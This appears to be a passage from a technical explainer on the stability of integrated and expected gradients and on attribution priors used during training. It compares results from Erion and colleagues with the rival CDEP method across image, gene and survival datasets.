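An accurate method can still be unstable in two senses. Its attributions can change because the user picked different references, or because the input changed slightly while the references stayed the same.

Two users of expected gradients get different attributions if each draws a separate background set from the same training data, whereas integrated gradients with a vector of zeros gives them the same ones. In a linear model with 100 references in each set, the typical difference is 14% of a feature's attribution for a patient whose value is one standard deviation from the mean. Making more draws from the same 100 references doesn't reduce this difference, because it comes from which references are in each set.

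If both users ran integrated gradients with a single random training example as the reference, their results would typically differ by 141%. Averaging over 100 references is therefore ten times as stable as using one. It is still less stable than using a fixed reference such as all zeros, which always gives both users the same result but can be a poor basis for comparison.

*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) observed this instability in DeepExplainer, a related method in the SHAP library that also averages over a background set. SHAP's documentation suggests using 100 random training samples. In a pilot experiment, both the attributions and the feature rankings fluctuated with small random sets. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) studies the same kind of method and proposes balancing the classes in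 the background set, which changes what each input is compared with as well as the stability of the comparison.

Using a different kind of reference can also change which feature ranks first, as it did for some houses in Hentschel's data. Aghababaei and colleagues found much less effect on text when they compared zeros, the average embedding, padding and the model's mask token as references for integrated gradients. Ablation scores were very similar, although the mask token was consistently the worst. But two maps can have the same ablation score while highlighting different words.

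When the user can't settle on a single reference, expected gradients can average over the plausible ones, so small changes to any one of them have little effect on the attributions. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* mentions this approach for a bank that is uncertain about its first forecast run.

### Stability when the input changes

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, warn that input changes too small to see can drastically alter an integrated gradients map without changing the prediction. Completeness doesn't prevent this because it constrains only the sum of the attributions, which can stay the same while the split between the features changes completely.

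*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) describes two common measures of this effect. Max-Sensitivity is the largest change in the attributions across many small random changes to the input, and Avg-Sensitivity is the average change. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports both for several methods. Lower values mean more stability.

| Method | Max-Sensitivity | Avg-Sensitivity |
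|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.448 | 1.072 |
| Integrated gradients, black reference, 50 steps | 1.207 | 0.951 |
| Integrated gradients, black reference, 100 steps | 1.203 | 0.947 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 noisy copies | 0.726 | 0.586 |

Integrated gradients was 17% less sensitive than the plain gradient by the first measure and 12% less by the second. Doubling the number of steps made almost no difference, so the remaining sensitivity must come mainly from the network's gradients rather than from errors in approximating the integral. SmoothGrad roughly halved the sensitivity, but low sensitivity doesn't prove that a method is accurate, because a method that gave every image the same map would have zero sensitivity.

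For expected gradients, one can derive a limit from these results for single references. If δ is a small change to the input and the references stay the same, the change in expected gradients is the average of the changes in integrated gradients. The size of an average can't exceed the average size, so

$$\big\lVert \mathrm{EG}(x+\delta) - \mathrm{EG}(x)\big\rVert \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\,\big\lVert \mathrm{IG}(x+\delta,x') - \mathrm{IG}(x,x')\big\rVert$$

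Expected gradients therefore changes no more than integrated gradients does with a typical reference from D, and it changes less if the changes for different references partly cancel. A single well-chosen reference could still be more stable. In a linear model all references are equally stable, because the attribution to feature i changes by w_iδ_i whichever reference is used.

Averaging over references also can't remove the effect of irregularities in the network's slopes near the input, because all the lines end there and are affected in a similar way. Irregular slopes near one reference affect only the lines that start there. Myana and colleagues address irregular slopes by giving the points along the line different weights. They split the change in the attributions into a part that comes from the model's own response and a part that comes from the change in the weights. Their bound on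 the second part shrinks as they raise a temperature setting, but their bound on the first part stays the same.

Anyone measuring this kind of stability for expected gradients has to reuse the same references and values of α, as in a comparison of two patients. Otherwise, with Captum's five draws, the sampling error could easily be larger than the effect of the change.

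## Using expected gradients while a model is trained

Five random draws are often too few to explain a prediction, but a single draw per training example can be enough to change how a model learns. Erion and colleagues designed expected gradients for use during training. Training normally adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, which measures its prediction errors. They add a penalty on the model's attributions, called an attribution prior:

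$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta; X, y) + \lambda\,\Omega\big(\Phi(\theta, X)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss on the data X with labels y, and Φ for the attributions of all features in all examples. The penalty Ω grows as the attributions move away from what people expect of a good model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Such a penalty can determine which model is learned when several fit the data equally well. In the earlier dataset with each patient's weight in both kilograms and pounds, all models of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with w₁ + w₂ = 1 make the same predictions and so have the same loss. Developers who want the model to ignore pounds can penalise the squared attribution of x₂, which is smallest at w₂ = 0.

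Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced the idea in 2017 by penalizing the gradients of features that a user had marked as irrelevant. Erion and colleagues object that saturation undermines this penalty and that users often can't say in advance which features should matter.

### Why integrated gradients costs too much

To explain a finished model, a program computes each attribution once. During training, the weights change after every batch (the small group of examples processed together), so the program has to recompute the attributions. It also has to work out how the weights affect the attributions, which means differentiating gradients.

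Integrated gradients requires 20 to 300 gradients per attribution. Erion and colleagues trained their MNIST network on 60,000 images for 60 epochs. At 50 gradients per attribution, the penalty alone would take 180 million gradients. They cite a text-classification study by Liu and Avci in which penalising integrated gradients made training up to 30 times slower, even though the program propagated gradients through only part of the network.

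With expected gradients, the program can estimate the attribution by drawing one reference and one α per example. This is the sampling algorithm with k = 1, and it reduces the number of gradients from 180 million to 3.6 million. The random errors from these single draws push the weights in different directions in different batches, so their effects largely cancel over thousands of batches.

The program can take the references from the current batch, so it needs no extra data. Suppose a batch contains patients A, B, C and D. Shifting the list by one place gives each patient a reference: B for A, C for B, D for C and A for D. With k = 1, every training example serves as a reference once per pass through the data. For k = 2, the program shifts the list again to give each patient a second reference.

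Erion and colleagues tested convergence speed on synthetic data with two correlated features, using a penalty to remove the model's dependence on one of them. Convergence times were 0.150 for expected gradients, 0.250 for plain gradients and 0.989 for integrated gradients. The published table gives no unit, but integrated gradients took 6.6 times as long as expected gradients. Using more than one draw per example required more gradients in total. This was a single simple problem, so the ratios may differ for large networks.

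### What a single draw penalises

The errors cancel completely only if the penalty is linear in the attributions, and useful penalties rarely are. If Z is the result of one draw for feature i, the average of k draws has an expected square of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{EG}}_i^{\,2}\big] = \mathrm{EG}_i^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}{k}$$

A squared penalty with k = 1 therefore also penalises the full variance of the draws, however many batches the training includes.

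This can be an advantage. Take f(x) = wx with the input 1 and the references 0 and 2. The exact attribution is 0 for any w, so penalising it would not reduce the model's dependence on x. Single draws give w or −w, which both have the square w², so penalising them does reduce the dependence. The difference is smaller over a whole dataset. In a linear model, single draws double the average squared attribution, which has the same effect as doubling λ. In a deep network, the variance of single draws also includes changes in slope along the line from each reference to the input, so the penalty favours models with steadier slopes.

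The case from the axioms is weaker for k = 1, because single draws don't satisfy completeness.

Restricting the network can make a single gradient enough for exact attributions. If a ReLU network has no bias terms (the constants that each layer normally adds), doubling the input doubles the output. The slopes are then constant along the line from zero to the input, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives integrated gradients exactly. But this works only with a reference of zeros, so a feature whose value is zero always gets zero attribution, a problem that expected gradients avoids.

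### Smoother attributions for images

For images, Erion and colleagues assume that neighbouring pixels should have similar effects on the prediction. Their penalty adds up the differences between the attributions of adjacent pixels:

$$\Omega_{\text{pixel}} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{r,c}\Big(\big|\phi^{\ell}_{r+1,c} - \phi^{\ell}_{r,c}\big| + \big|\phi^{\ell}_{r,c+1} - \phi^{\ell}_{r,c}\big|\Big)$$

Here φ is the attribution of the pixel in row r and column c of image ℓ. A network could lower this sum by shrinking all its attributions, without making them smoother relative to their size. To prevent this, the program first divides each attribution map by its standard deviation.

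On CIFAR-10, they chose the λ that gave the smoothest attributions while keeping accuracy within 10% of a network trained without the penalty. They then added random noise to the test images. At high noise levels, the penalised network was more than twice as accurate as the unpenalised one, although neither had been trained specifically to resist noise. A smoothness penalty on plain gradients did not give this robustness.

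The penalty lowered accuracy on clean images, as Erion and colleagues report in the preprint and its supplement:

| Dataset and setting | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, λ = 0.001 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, λ = 0.0001 | 0.930 | 0.925 |
| MNIST, λ = 0.01 | 0.9925 | 0.9836 |
| ImageNet, 1 extra pass through the data | 0.709 | 0.699 |
| ImageNet, 1.25 extra passes | 0.709 | 0.674 |

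The large gain in robustness on CIFAR-10 came with a drop in accuracy of eight percentage points. With the weaker penalty, accuracy fell by only half a point, but the gain in robustness was modest, and penalizing plain gradients also gave a small gain. Expected gradients therefore had a clear advantage over plain gradients only at the setting that reduced accuracy the most.

The evidence from MNIST is less consistent. The published article reports much greater robustness with expected gradients than with a gradient penalty. The preprint's supplement, which also allows a 1% loss of accuracy, describes the two penalties as performing similarly, although the caption to its graph reports better results for expected gradients.

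On ImageNet, the penalty made the attribution maps clearer whether Erion and colleagues computed them with expected gradients, integrated gradients or plain gradients. This suggests that training changed how the network uses pixels. If the network had only adapted to one attribution method, its maps would probably not look smoother under the others.

### Random points or many references?

Expected gradients differs from integrated gradients in using many references and in picking random points on the lines. To separate the effects of these two changes, Erion and colleagues also trained networks with one fixed reference and a random α. With enough draws, this single-reference version converges to integrated gradients. When used during training, however, it made networks much more robust to noise than integrated gradients at fixed points did. Networks trained with either this version or full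 expected gradients were far more robust than those trained with any other method tested. Erion and colleagues conclude that random interpolation accounted for most of the improvement over integrated gradients.

The robustness results are therefore weak evidence for averaging over references. Random points probably help because a penalty at a few fixed points leaves the slopes between them unconstrained, while a random point can fall anywhere on the line. But only the version that used many references could produce maps that highlighted important regions in both the foreground and the background.

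### Similar attributions for related genes

In the second experiment, Erion and colleagues predicted how well cancer drugs work from the gene activity of patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. Biologists already know many of the interactions between genes, and a database lists them as a graph in which W_ij is the strength of the link between genes i and j. The penalty is

$$\Omega_{\text{graph}} = \sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,\big(\bar\phi_i - \bar\phi_j\big)^2$$

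where φ̄_i is the average absolute attribution of gene i over all samples. If two genes with a link of strength 1 have averages of 3 and 1, they add 4 to the penalty. If both averages are 2, they add nothing.

The data contained 30,816 patient-drug pairs, drawn from 218 patients and 145 drugs. No patient appeared in both the training and the test set, so the test measured prediction for new patients. The researchers first trained a network normally, then added five passes that alternated between reducing the prediction error and reducing the penalty, with k = 10. They repeated the training ten times on different random splits of the data and compared R², the share of the variance in drug response that the network explained.

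| Comparison | t | P |
|---|---|---|
| Real gene graph against no penalty | 3.59 | 0.002 |
| Randomized graph against no penalty | 1.25 | 0.23 |
| Equal squared penalty on all attributions against no penalty | 1.7 | 0.12 |
| Real gene graph against a graph convolutional network | 3.30 | 0.004 |

The t statistic divides the average difference by its standard error. A graph convolutional network builds the gene graph into its architecture, so the last comparison shows that the penalty was a more effective way to use the same kind of knowledge. The graph penalty did not help significantly when applied to plain gradients. Extra training without a penalty also made no significant difference (P = 0.76 in the preprint).

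The randomized graph is the most informative control because it keeps the number of links and removes only the biological information. However, the table compares each graph with the unpenalised network, and a significant result for one but not the other doesn't establish that the real graph performs better than the randomized one. The ten splits also reuse the same 218 patients, so the results are not independent and the true P values are probably larger.

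The penalised network's top genes belonged to many more known biological pathways (155 against 2 in the preprint's supplement). This is weaker evidence than the gain in R², because the penalty is designed to spread credit over linked genes, and more pathways would therefore appear even if the predictions were no better.

### Fewer features from 100 patients

The third penalty favours models that rely on few features, which could let a hospital estimate risk from fewer tests. A common way to get such models is an L1 penalty, which adds up absolute values. However, an L1 penalty on the attributions would treat a model whose four features have average absolute attributions of 10, 0, 0 and 0 the same as a model where each feature has 2.5, because both sum to 10.

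Erion and colleagues instead use the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For p features it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\big|\bar\phi_i - \bar\phi_j\big|}{2p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\bar\phi_i}, \qquad \Omega_{\text{sparse}} = -2G$$

G is 0.75 for the model with one important feature and 0 for the model with four equally important features. The minus sign makes training favour unequal importance across features.

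The researchers predicted ten-year survival from a US health survey of 13,000 people, using 35 variables expanded to 118 features. To simulate scarce data, they trained each network on 100 patients, used another 100 to choose λ, and tested it on everyone else. They repeated this 200 times with new random samples. All 100 training patients served as references, so k was 100 here.

The sparse penalty gave models that used fewer features and ranked patients' chances of survival more accurately than the other approaches in the main comparison. The closest approach was an L1 penalty on all the network's weights, with t = 4.31 for the difference in accuracy. Over 200 repetitions, this means the average gain was about 0.3 standard deviations of the differences. If the differences are roughly normal, the sparse penalty would be more accurate in about 62% of repetitions, so its advantage is statistically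 clear but far from guaranteed on any one sample of 100 patients.

Both the Gini coefficient and expected gradients contributed to the result. In the preprint's supplement, their combination beat the Gini penalty on plain gradients (t = 15.1) and an L1 penalty on expected gradients (t = 11.5). The L1 penalty on the weights, which uses no attributions, came closer to the combination's performance than either. Using better attributions is therefore not enough if the penalty on them is poorly chosen.

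### The dispute over CDEP

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) proposed a rival method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), in *Interpretations are Useful*. As data pass through the network, CDEP splits each layer's output into the contribution of a chosen group of features and the contribution of everything else. Developers can then penalise the group's contribution to the final output without differentiating a gradient.

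Rieger and colleagues' main test used photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign images contained coloured patches and none of the cancerous ones did, so an ordinary network learned to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion was benign. CDEP penalised the patches' contribution and raised the F1 score on the full test set from 0.56 to 0.60. They left expected gradients out of this comparison because of its "prohibitively slow training and large memory requirements".

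Erion and colleagues disputed this in the preprint's supplement. They trained the full network on the same photographs and found that expected gradients processed more batches per second than CDEP and used less memory. They limited all methods to four images per batch, the most that fit on their graphics card with CDEP. They attributed CDEP's reported speed to preprocessing and suspected that its inventors ran expected gradients with too many draws.

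The preprocessing matters because Rieger and colleagues froze the early layers and trained only the last few. CDEP can compute the patches' contribution up to the end of the frozen layers once and store it. Expected gradients cannot do this, because every draw creates a new interpolation point that must pass through the whole network. The two claims about speed can therefore both be right, since CDEP could be faster for fine-tuning the last layers and expected gradients for training a full network.

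Rieger and colleagues' own measurements on DecoyMNIST, where a grey patch in a corner gives away the digit, show no general advantage for CDEP either:

| Method | Seconds per pass through the data | Peak memory (GB) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.7 | 0.027 | 60.1% |
| CDEP | 17.1 | 0.068 | 97.2% |
| Penalty on plain gradients | 11.2 | 0.046 | 99.0% |
| Expected gradients | 17.8 | 0.046 | 97.8% |

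CDEP was only 4% faster than expected gradients but used about 50% more memory. The plain gradient penalty was the fastest and had the highest average accuracy, so expected gradients is not always worth the extra time.

The type of penalty also affects which method is practical. The smoothness penalty needs a separate attribution for every pixel, and CDEP would need an extra pass through the network for each one, or about a thousand passes for a CIFAR-10 image. Erion and colleagues accept that CDEP is likely to be more efficient when developers need attributions for only a few groups of features and train only part of the network. In the published article, which is milder than the preprint, they describe the two methods as suited to different types of prior.

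Another test shows a limit of penalising single features. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit its own colour in the training images and inverted the colours in the test images. An unpenalised network classified 0.2% of the test images correctly, because it had learned the colours instead of the shapes. CDEP reached 31.0% by penalising the contributions of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape. Expected gradients reached 10.0%, the same as guessing, and only when the penalty was so strong that the network gave the same answer for every image. The inventors of expected gradients recommended a variant that penalises differences between the attributions of the red, green and blue channels, but it did no better.
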